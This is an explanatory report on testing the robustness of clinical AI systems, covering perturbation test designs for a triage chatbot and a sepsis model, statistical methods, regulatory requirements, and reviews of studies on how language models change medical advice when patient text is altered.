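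The main weakness of a specification is that it contains only the variation its writers thought of. Few writers would have listed normal laboratory results as something that might stop ChatGPT Health from showing a crisis line. Adding a broader search is therefore sensible, and Xian and colleagues accept that testers can combine the two approaches. Their article is a commentary, so it offers no experiment showing that tailored tests predict failures in hospitals better than generic ones. Their example specifications also set no limit on how many failures are acceptable, so a tester would have to add one.

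Some benchmarks already include tailored perturbations. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that interpret medical images against 40 types of perturbation, 28 of them specific to medicine. On questions about the altered images, performance dropped by under 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model.

### A design for the triage chatbot

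Suppose a hospital wants to offer a chatbot that advises adults how urgently to seek care, using the four levels from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department). The worst error is to give an emergency any level below D. Telling patients to stay at home when they need to see a doctor the next day is also dangerous. An unnecessary emergency visit does less harm, but many of them would overload the department.

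The tester then reads a sample of real patient messages and notes how they differ from the tidy cases that clinicians write for tests. Each difference becomes a perturbation with an expected answer:

| Variation in real messages | Perturbation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| typing errors | drop or swap letters as often as patients do | same level |
| everyday language | "breathless on exertion" → "puffed out on the stairs" | same level |
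| a relative plays the symptoms down | add "he says it's nothing" | same level |
| irrelevant reassurance | add normal blood results that have no bearing on the problem | same level |
| a missing detail | delete how long the pain has lasted | same level, a more urgent one, or a question |
| a new warning sign | add "I have to sleep sitting up" to a message about mild breathlessness | a more urgent level |

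The last row is there because a chatbot that gave every message the same level would pass all the others.

Clinicians have to confirm the expected answers case by case. Adding "He says it's nothing" should not affect the advice for crushing chest pain, but it might reasonably lower the urgency of a mild headache. At least two clinicians should grade each altered message without seeing the original or the chatbot's answer. If they no longer agree on the expected level, the tester removes the message and reports how many were removed. The tester has to do this before running the chatbot on the messages, or they could discard inconvenient failures as invalid.

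The tester also writes down the pass criterion before the first run. For example, the hospital might require 95% confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of altered emergencies, and allow unnecessary emergency referrals to rise by at most five percentage points. The plan should fix the model version, its settings, the number of repeats and how to score a refusal or a follow-up question. Six perturbations and four measures produce 24 results, and a tester without a plan could report only the most favorable ones.

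### A design for the sepsis model

The most harmful error for the sepsis model is a missing or late alert for a patient who develops sepsis. To measure this, the tester can replay each patient's whole stay and compare the time of the first alert with and without alterations to the data. Counting individual scores would exaggerate the failure, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and an alert that disappears from one score may return with the next. Clinicians decide how long a delay is acceptable, for example one hour.

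| Variation in hospital records | Perturbation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| a repeat blood sample | add noise based on measured variation | first alert at most an hour later |
| a slow laboratory | delay each lactate result by two hours | first alert at most two hours later |
| a nurse estimates the breathing rate | round it to the nearest multiple of four | first alert at most an hour later |
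| a typing error | enter a temperature of 38.7 °C as 387 | the software rejects the value |
| a worsening patient | raise lactate and change nothing else | the score doesn't fall |

Clinicians can approve the ranges and the rules for combining values, then review a random sample of the noisy records, since there are thousands and they can't inspect them all. The correct answer comes from the hospital's records, which show whether the patient developed sepsis. A simulated measurement error doesn't change that outcome, but a simulated deterioration might. The tester should also replay stays without sepsis, because noise can create alerts as well as remove them.

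### How large should the noise be?

A blood result varies for two main reasons. The level in a stable person's blood fluctuates from day to day, and an analyser gives slightly different readings for the same sample. Laboratories express each source as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If the within-person variation CVi and the analytical variation CVa are independent, their variances add:

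combined variation = √(CVi² + CVa²)

Suppose the sepsis model also uses creatinine as an input. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. With an illustrative CVi of 4.5% and CVa of 2.0%, the combined variation is √(20.25 + 4) ≈ 4.9%. For a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the standard deviation is about 0.05 mg/dL.

The recorded value contains one random error, and a repeat sample would contain another. To simulate a repeat sample, the tester therefore multiplies the combined variation by √2, which gives 7.0%. About 95% of repeat results would fall within 1.96 × 7.0% ≈ 14% of the recorded value, or between 0.86 and 1.14 mg/dL. To simulate rerunning the same sample on the same analyser, the tester uses only the analytical variation, which reduces the noise to √2 × 2.0% ≈ 2.8%.

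Many testers set ε as a fraction of the standard deviation across all patients. That standard deviation measures how much patients differ from each other, and a few people with kidney failure can make it very large. The next table compares the two approaches, assuming population standard deviations of 1.5 mg/dL for creatinine and 5 mmol/L for sodium. For sodium, the table uses a CVi of 0.5% and a CVa of 0.6%.

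| Recorded value | Range for 95% of repeat samples | Range with ε = 0.5 population standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| creatinine 1.0 mg/dL | ±0.14 | ±0.75 |
| creatinine 6.0 mg/dL | ±0.82 | ±0.75 |
| sodium 140 mmol/L | ±3.0 | ±2.5 |

For the patient with a creatinine of 1.0, the population-based budget is more than five times too large. It allows a value of 1.75, although doctors already treat a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours as a sign of acute kidney injury. A model that correctly raised its risk score in response would fail the test. The same budget is slightly too small for the other two rows, so reducing ε to suit the first patient would make the budget even less suitable for the others.

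Testers can find figures for within-person variation in the biological variation database of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, and figures for analytical variation in a laboratory's quality-control records. Most within-person studies use healthy volunteers in a steady state. In a patient with a serious infection, a change between two samples may be a real change in the illness, so the tester can be confident only that the analytical variation is noise. The percentages may also differ at high values, such as the creatinine of 6.0 in the table.

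A noise test draws from these distributions, ideally with realistic correlations between columns. An adversarial test can use the 95% ranges as its limits, but a record with every value at the edge of its range would be extremely rare, so a failure found only in such records is much less urgent than one that appears in ordinary draws.

### Subtracting run-to-run variation

The sepsis model gives the same score whenever it receives the same record, but a chatbot may answer the same message differently. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 messages twice without changing them, and the urgency level differs in 6% of pairs. When the tester rewords the messages, the level differs from the original answer in 8%. The rewording added only two percentage points to the flip rate, so reporting 8% would overstate its effect fourfold.

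Even the two-point difference may be due to chance, because if the two sets of flips are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points, which includes zero. A tester with access to a model's settings could reduce the randomness, but the test would then use a different configuration from the one patients use.

Subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose the chatbot answers "emergency" to one message half the time, and a rewording makes it stop giving that answer altogether. Two answers to the original differ 50% of the time. An answer to the original and an answer to the rewording also differ 50% of the time, so the subtraction gives zero even though the rewording has removed every warning. In general, if the probability of "emergency" is p for the original and q for the rewording,

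extra flips = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

This is close to zero whenever p is close to one half, regardless of q. The tester therefore needs to send each version several times and compare how often each answer appears.

### Testing whether the answers have shifted

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend this comparison to free text, where no two answers may be identical. Their method works with any model that can be sampled repeatedly:

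1. Send the original and the altered prompt k times each.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt. This shows how much the answers vary without any perturbation.
4. Calculate the similarity of every pair made up of one answer to the original and one to the altered prompt.
5. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
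6. Pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Do this B times.

If the perturbation has no effect, the real grouping should look like one of the random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random groupings with a divergence at least as large) ÷ (1 + B)

The shuffling needs no new calls to the model. It rearranges the answers instead of the similarities because the similarities are not independent, since each answer contributes to many of them.

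In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as comedian or child to shift them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant shift for any of the four medical roles, and together they shifted significantly in five of the eight tests with other roles. The researchers conclude that the smaller models they tested are less robust. Their results support this for Gemma-2-9B, which shifted for three medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B, another smaller model, behaved as expected in seven of its eight tests, one more than GPT-4. Phi-3-mini showed no significant shift for any role, which could mean that it was stable or that its answers varied too much for the test to detect a shift.

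A second experiment is closer to a clinical test. The models used British guidelines to recommend treatment for patients at risk of heart disease. "Control" changes, such as a different name, should not have affected the recommendation, while "target" changes, such as a cholesterol value that put the patient in another risk group, should have. For each model, Rauba and colleagues calculated the share of target changes that produced a significant shift and the share of control changes that wrongly did so. This penalises a model that reacts to every change as well as one that reacts to none. Phi-3 was the best choice if wrong shifts were acceptable for 1% of control changes, and Mistral-7B was the best choice at 5%.

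The test detects only differences that the embedding represents. Like the similarity checks in text attacks, it might therefore miss a "not" that reverses the advice. Rauba and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the choice of embedding and effects were harder to detect in longer prompts. They describe the work as conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence.

A triage tester can count urgency levels instead of using embeddings. Suppose the chatbot answers "emergency" in 18 of 20 runs with the original message and 11 of 20 with the rewording. Shuffling the 40 answers gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would pass the usual 0.05 threshold if this were the only test. With six perturbations, however, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is about one in four. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides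 the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008, so the tester would need more runs before drawing a conclusion.

### Paired tests across many patients

To find out whether a rewording makes the chatbot miss more emergencies overall, the tester can send it the original and reworded versions of many cases. Suppose the chatbot catches 180 of 200 urgent cases in their original form. After the rewording, it misses 14 that it had caught and catches 6 that it had missed, so the total falls to 172.

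McNemar's test uses only the 20 cases whose result changed. If the rewording made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would then be about 0.12, which is the test's p-value. An ordinary comparison of 180 with 172 would treat the two sets of answers as coming from different patients and give a p-value of about 0.22. Run-to-run variation doesn't bias McNemar's test, because it causes changes in both directions equally often, but it makes a real effect harder to detect.

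The chatbot caught four percentage points fewer emergencies after the rewording, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 8.3, so a p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the rewording is harmless. With twice as many cases and the same proportions (28 emergencies newly missed and 12 newly caught), the p-value would be 0.017. If the pass criterion were "no significant difference", a developer could pass by using fewer test cases. A better criterion is that the whole confidence interval must lie below a maximum acceptable loss set in advance. With a limit of five points, the chatbot would fail.

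### Rare failures

A model that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of almost 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a service that receives 20,000 emergency messages a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 missed emergencies.

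To show that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, as the hospital requires, the tester therefore needs about 300 altered emergencies with no misses. If the chatbot misses one, the tester needs 473 to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a miss, far more than clinicians could check by hand.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester could produce 300 messages by rewording 30 cases ten times each, but rewordings of the same case may succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Adding different patients and conditions is therefore more useful than adding more rewordings of the same cases.

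The limit applies only to messages like those the tester sampled. It does not cover unusual wordings that an attacker might search for, or messages from patients that differ from the sample.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a test rewords each case ten times, and the chatbot fails on 3% of the rewordings. If the failures are independent, the share of cases with at least one failure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. The same results can therefore be reported as 97% average accuracy or 74% robust accuracy (the share of cases with no failures). With 100 rewordings per case, robust accuracy would fall to about 5%, so the figure has little meaning unless the tester also reports the number of rewordings.

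Failures may instead be concentrated in certain patients. If the chatbot fails on all ten rewordings for 3% of patients and on none for the rest, the average failure rate is still 3%, but only 3% of patients have a failure. Concentrated failures need a different response, because the chatbot probably handles a particular condition incorrectly. The tester should look at the number of failures per patient as well as the average failure rate and the share of patients with a failure.

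A patient usually sends one message, so the average is the better guide to how many people would get wrong advice, as long as the sample reflects how often each wording occurs. Xian and colleagues recommend a measure for individual cases when every case must meet a minimum standard. For a chatbot, that measure also needs a control that repeats the original message. If random variation alone causes a 3% failure rate, sending the same message ten times without any rewording will produce at least one failure for 26% of patients.

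### Weighing dangerous errors against cautious ones

A flip from "emergency" to "see a doctor tomorrow" is more harmful than the reverse. One way to account for this is to give each dangerous flip a weight w:

harm score = w × dangerous flips + cautious flips

Suppose that rewording 1,000 messages causes ten dangerous and five cautious flips in model A, and six dangerous and 45 cautious flips in model B. Model A has far fewer flips in total, but if a dangerous flip counts ten times as much as a cautious one (w = 10), both models score 105. Model B is safer only if clinicians consider a missed emergency more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

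The clinicians should choose the weight before they see the results, and the tester should report whether another reasonable weight would change the ranking. With a single score, a model that makes too many dangerous errors can still pass if it makes few cautious ones. Separate limits for the two kinds of error prevent this, and also prevent a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital from passing.

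### What regulators and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people. Noise tests and realistic rewordings are relevant evidence for this requirement. Adversarial tests are relevant to the fifth paragraph, which requires resilience against outsiders who try to manipulate a system and mentions adversarial examples (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Developers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare robustness results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further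 legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

None of these obligations applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This clearly covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that people consult at home. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

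Medical devices, which could include a sepsis model, come under Annex I. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, notes that under the 2026 amendments the Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to them. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against such an exemption in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release issued in September as EU health ministers met.

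The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, and systems that follow them are presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month. Developers therefore have no harmonised robustness standard to follow.

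The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). FDA guidance contains recommendations that aren't legally binding. The most relevant document is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its main expectations include validation across representative populations and monitoring for declining performance after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance.

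The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI model and the methods for testing them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each update. A perturbation test with a fixed pass criterion could be one of those methods. For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model could commit to running the model on the same altered hospital stays after each retraining, and to withholding the update if too many alerts disappeared or came late.

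The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for a range of inputs. A hospital could borrow ideas from the series to test a gradient-boosted sepsis model, but models built from decision trees are outside its scope.

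## How do clinical language models respond to altered patient text?

Changing the tone, spelling or layout of a patient's message often changes the advice a language model gives, even when the medical facts stay the same. Average accuracy usually changes much less, because some answers get worse while others get better. This is the main reason two detailed studies, one from 2025 and one from 2026, seem to contradict each other.

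### Nine changes to patients' questions

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' questions in nine ways and compared the models' advice before and after. The test set contained 61 cancer cases, each with a patient summary written by GPT-4 and a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It excluded conditions that depend on sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

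GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version at least three times. The smaller Llama model, Llama-3-8B, then labeled every answer by whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get further clinical resources such as a test.

Advice about managing at home changed most. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it changed after each perturbation than after resending the same message. "Care reduced" means the model's advice changed to managing at home. "Wrongly reduced" means it changed this way although a clinician had judged that the patient needed more care.

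| Change to the message | Made by | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colourful language ("Oh god, …") | Llama-3-8B | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | Llama-3-8B | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gender swapped | Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| gender removed | Llama-3-8B | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| typing errors | script | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
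| exclamation marks for full stops | script | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| extra spaces and line breaks | script | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| all lower case | script | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| all capitals | script | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases with a reliable answer from a clinician, which make up about 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Advice about seeing a clinician was more stable, with 0.9 to 5.4 points of extra changes.

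Because Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted run-to-run variation, randomness in the models' answers does not explain these figures. But subtracting it can hide real effects, so the figures may be too low.

The researchers also tried to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, but the paper's text and table contradict each other on the results. The text reports that the perturbations changed the advice in 24% of cases, on the assumption that identical messages always got identical advice. The table gives 24% as the rate for unaltered messages, and 24.2% to 32.5% for self-management advice after a perturbation. Typing in capitals changed the advice for about a quarter of patients if the text is right, but for almost nobody if the table is right. The experiment therefore can't confirm the main result.

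The four changes that Llama-3-8B wrote have the largest effects, averaging 9.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the five made by a script. Part of that difference may come from altered content. Llama-3-8B was instructed to use words such as "really" and "very" for colourful language, which can make a symptom sound worse, and "possibly" and "maybe" for uncertain language. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who is unsure whether they have a rash. The researchers checked the rewritten messages by hand, but a small shift in severity is easy to miss. A script that changes only capitals, punctuation, spaces and a few letters is much less likely to alter a symptom, so 6.3 points is the safer estimate.

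Even the scripted changes were sometimes more severe than ordinary carelessness would produce. The typing-error script changed or inserted letters at 3% of positions, and the printed example has four stray letters in a 30-word question (including "gshould" and "somekthing"). The researchers left the structured part of the cancer records unchanged, including the medication list, so the study shows little about misspelt or substituted drug names.

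### Which patients received less care?

All nine perturbations significantly increased the number of patients whom the models wrongly told to manage at home. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 5.9 points. Lower case, which many people use when typing on a phone, had the third largest, at 4.6 points. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as exclamation marks did, but did not significantly increase reduced care.

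Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so better answers elsewhere must have offset some of the wrong reductions in care. They set out to show that answers change under perturbation, and do not claim that a particular perturbation reliably improves or worsens them.

Women fared worse than men on most measures. After most perturbations, advice about seeing a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often told women, wrongly, that they didn't need to see one. Extra spaces alone led to about seven percentage points more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, even before any perturbation, but the models more often told women to manage at home when they shouldn't have.

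The women and men in the data had different complaints, so these gaps do not prove that the models treated the same complaint differently. Swapping the gender within a case is a more direct test, and it changed self-management advice by 7.8 points more than resending the message unchanged. That figure combines swaps in both directions, so it doesn't show which gender received worse advice.

The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients each model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The best model was right only 55% of the time, so these groups are a poor guide to the patients' actual gender. The models may instead have based their guesses on the type of complaint. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed was a woman, possibly because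 it associated the more urgent cases with men.

Doctors may also respond to a patient's tone, so a complete test needs a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how changes in gender, style and format affect the treatment choices of models and clinicians. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models lost accuracy even on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same.

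### Simulated conversations

Gourabathina and colleagues then tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from American medical licensing exams. The model either read a written description of the case, asked a simulated patient one question, held a longer conversation with the patient, or read a summary of that conversation. The researchers did not test colourful or uncertain language here because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases.

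All seven remaining perturbations reduced accuracy in all four settings, by between 5.2 and 9.1 points. The paper concludes that conversation amplifies the problem, but its own averages do not support this:

| Setting | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| written description | 7.5 |
| one question | 6.9 |
| longer conversation | 7.6 |
| summary of the conversation | 7.2 |

It is puzzling that accuracy fell about as much in conversation as when a model read the altered text directly. GPT-4 played the patient and had instructions to reply in plain, short sentences, so if the researchers altered only the case description it read, few of the typing errors or stray spaces should have survived in its replies. Some of the loss may therefore have come from how GPT-4 understood the altered case. Differences in accuracy between men and women also tended to persist in conversation if they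 were present beforehand, though swapping or removing gender narrowed them.

### Typing errors, homophones and missing words

Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested a GPT model and a Llama model on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering a question about a medical note. They also tested BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, on the first two tasks.

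The tests used three kinds of alteration, each at three levels. Typing errors and deletions affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the text, and homophones, such as "decease" for "disease", replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. Performance counted as "stable" if it fell by less than 5% of its original value, and as "catastrophic" if it fell by more than half.

Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 results (55.9%) and catastrophic in 15 (5.6%). The 270 results are not separate experiments, however. The counts match three types of change at three levels, with every combination of model and task scored on three or four metrics. That leaves 72 different set-ups, the number that the researchers use when they compare the types of change:

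| Change | Better | Stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Performance was stable or better in 32 of the 48 set-ups with typing errors or homophones, but in only 8 of the 24 set-ups with deletions. Twelve of the 15 catastrophic results came from judging the sentiment of tweets, a task that has little to do with medicine. The other three came from medical abstracts, and none came from questions about medical notes.

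Deletion differs from the other changes because it removes evidence. In one example, "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, becomes "scleral", so the question no longer names the symptom it asks about. A model that gives a different answer may be responding correctly to what is left. When half of the eligible words are missing, the best response is often to ask for them, but that counts as a failure when responses are scored against the original answer. The poor results under deletion therefore show how much the tasks depend on the missing words and are weak evidence that the models are fragile.

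*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found a related difference between models on medical exam questions. Missing medical history affected Gemini 1.5 Flash more, while GPT-4o stayed fairly stable across different kinds of missing information. Stability is an advantage only if the remaining facts still support the answer. When a decisive part of the history is missing, a model that stays confident may be more dangerous than one whose answer changes.

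An improved score can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract about gallbladder cancer that the dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model first classified it as a tumour, which is just as reasonable. After misspellings obscured the most important word in the text, "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the digestive category and its score went up.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

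The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues scored overall performance, in which newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones, while Gourabathina and colleagues counted every change in advice. They also separately counted wrong advice to reduce care, a measure much closer to what a hospital needs to know.

The tasks also differ. A tweet or an abstract usually contains several clues to its category, so a model can still classify it correctly without one of them. Advice on whether to stay at home is often a close judgement, so a small change in how the model reads the message can change the advice. Joshi and colleagues also included five worked examples in each prompt, which may have made the answers more consistent.

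The study with the more reassuring results altered the text more heavily, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the disagreement. Its lightest typing errors affected 10% of the text, compared with 3% of letter positions in the other study.

One conflict between the two studies remains. Gourabathina and colleagues also measured accuracy in their diagnosis experiments, and it fell by about seven points. Joshi and colleagues would have counted this as a decrease, because seven points is more than 5% of any starting accuracy. The results may differ because naming a disease without a list of options is harder than sorting abstracts, but nobody has tested this explanation by running both tasks with the same models and perturbations.

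Both studies altered every message, but errors are less common in real messages. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of health searches contain a typing error. If 14% of patient messages also contained errors, and those errors were as disruptive as the ones in the 2025 study, they would change self-management advice for about one patient in 100 (0.14 × 7.0 points). The true figure could be higher, since messages are longer than searches, or lower, since most real messages contain fewer errors than the altered ones.

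### False claims and everyday words

Patients sometimes repeat false claims they have read. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, compared the effect of such claims with the effect of everyday language. They put a false health claim before each question, with a note that evidence did not support it. Separately, they replaced medical terms with lay terms from a consumer health dictionary. Four small models answered 100 questions from each of three datasets.

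False claims reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on average and lay terms by only 1.4. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | False claim | Lay terms |
|---|---|---|
| judge a tweet's stance on COVID-19 vaccines | −12.3 | −0.5 |
| answer a research question from an abstract | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| answer a clinical exam question | −3.5 | −2.3 |

The exam questions are the closest to clinical advice, and the two changes had similar effects on them. The large loss on tweets may partly reflect the design of the test. In one case, the researchers placed the claim that natural immunity is always better than vaccination before a tweet that welcomed a vaccine, and all four models stopped classifying the tweet as favourable. The models may have treated the claim as true, or as part of the text to be classified.

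Flip rates again varied more than accuracy. Across models and tasks, false claims changed between 5% and 38% of answers. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 nano lost 8, because more of the answers GPT-4.1 nano changed had been correct. The confidence intervals with and without false claims overlap for three of the four models in Zhao and Yang's table, although Zhao and Yang report that they do not overlap. The exception is Mistral-7B, which lost 12.4 points.

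How confidently the patient states a claim may also matter. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* describes GPT-4o as highly susceptible to definitive statements in prompts and recommends hedged wording. This advice has limited use for patients, who are unlikely to know which of their beliefs are wrong.

The small effect of lay language is encouraging, but the test replaced only individual terms. A patient who writes "my chest feels funny" also leaves out details that a doctor would have recorded, and replacing terms cannot reproduce that. Even replacing terms can change a model's answer. In one exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the lay version renamed laboratory tests, including prothrombin time, which measures how fast blood clots. Two of the four models switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

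### Exam questions in English and Spanish

In *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026) altered exam questions in English and Spanish to test whether medical training makes a model more robust. One of their datasets, CareQA, has about 5,600 questions, available in both languages, from Spanish healthcare training exams. The table gives the percentage that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. It also gives the Spanish results for Marmoka, a version of Llama that the researchers trained further on Spanish medical text and medical instructions.

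| Change | Llama, English | Llama, Spanish | Marmoka, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.9 | 58.6 | 63.3 |
| options in a different order | 65.5 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| options labelled with random letters | 62.9 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| extra option, "None of the others" | 57.1 | 50.3 | 57.0 |
| question and options paraphrased | 58.7 | 49.2 | 53.8 |
| correct option replaced by "None of the others" | 34.8 | 31.0 | 25.5 |

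On unaltered questions, Llama scored 7.3 points lower in Spanish than in English, about the same drop as paraphrasing caused in English. For a hospital whose patients write in Spanish, testing the model in Spanish may matter more than testing it on paraphrases. Marmoka answered more Spanish questions correctly than Llama, but paraphrasing lowered both models' scores by about 9.5 points. Marmoka's extra training improved its knowledge or its Spanish, but didn't make it more robust to rewording.

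The last row shows the largest losses, but they are hard to interpret. Removing the correct option changes the task, since the model must reject every remaining answer instead of recognising a good one. Patients' messages don't come with four answer options, so this test is better at detecting exam technique than at predicting how a model will handle a message. Llama lost less than the medical models here but lost more when "None of the others" was only an extra option. The researchers suggest that Llama may choose that option more readily, which would help only when it is correct.

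The paraphrasing results also depend on two skills, because each model rewrote the questions before answering them. When the researchers checked 21 English examples per model, they found that one medical model, Aloe-Beta, had removed clinical details and changed patients' demographics, sometimes enough to change the correct answer. A low score after paraphrasing can therefore mean that the model is bad at rewriting rather than sensitive to wording. A better test would give every model the same clinician-approved paraphrases.

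Alkaeed (2026) is much more alarmed about rewording, warning in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that models change diagnoses and give harmful advice after minor edits. The main results are modest, however. Alkaeed altered 100 exam questions by replacing medical terms or changing sentence structure, and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% in the worst condition. The other measures compare the wording of the answers or check whether the model followed instructions, and Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. Some substitutions were also wrong, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

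In Alkaeed's review of earlier work, misspelt words and synonyms had little effect on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Irrelevant sentences disrupted smaller models more, reducing Llama 2's performance by 20% and Mistral's by 38%. The review also mentions a report that misspelt drug names can lead to prescribing errors, but Alkaeed did not test drug names separately.

### Irrelevant details in psychiatric risk ratings

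Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested the effect of irrelevant details. They created 50 artificial psychiatric patients, each described by 15 relevant features, and asked four models to rate each patient's risk of needing hospital admission. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour, pet preference and recycling habits, in random batches of five. Each model rated every version five times under each of four prompts, one neutral and three emphasising logic, human impact or clinical judgement.

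The outcome was the absolute difference between the average rating with and without the added details. This difference is positive even if the details have no effect, because two averages of five random ratings rarely match exactly. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s, run-to-run variation alone produces an average difference of about 0.5s. It is more useful to check whether the difference grows as the researchers add details, since random variation of constant size would not make it grow.

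Results varied by model. Differences grew significantly for GPT-4o mini under all four prompts and for Llama 3.3 70B under three. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper reports growth under the neutral and clinical-judgement prompts, but the clinical-judgement result (p = 0.012) does not meet the researchers' corrected significance threshold of about 0.004. Most of the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash were not significant. The abstract nevertheless describes a significant effect across all models and prompts.

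The models' responses also depended on the prompt. Asking for a logical, causal explanation shifted Gemini's ratings considerably, regardless of how many details the patient record contained, and changed how Claude responded as the number of details increased. A hospital that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another may therefore get results that differ from its tests.

Some of the added details may have been relevant. Coffee, for instance, can disturb sleep and worsen anxiety, so a psychiatrist might want to know about it. The artificial patients also have no true outcomes, so the study can detect unstable ratings but can't show whether the original ratings were better than the altered ones.

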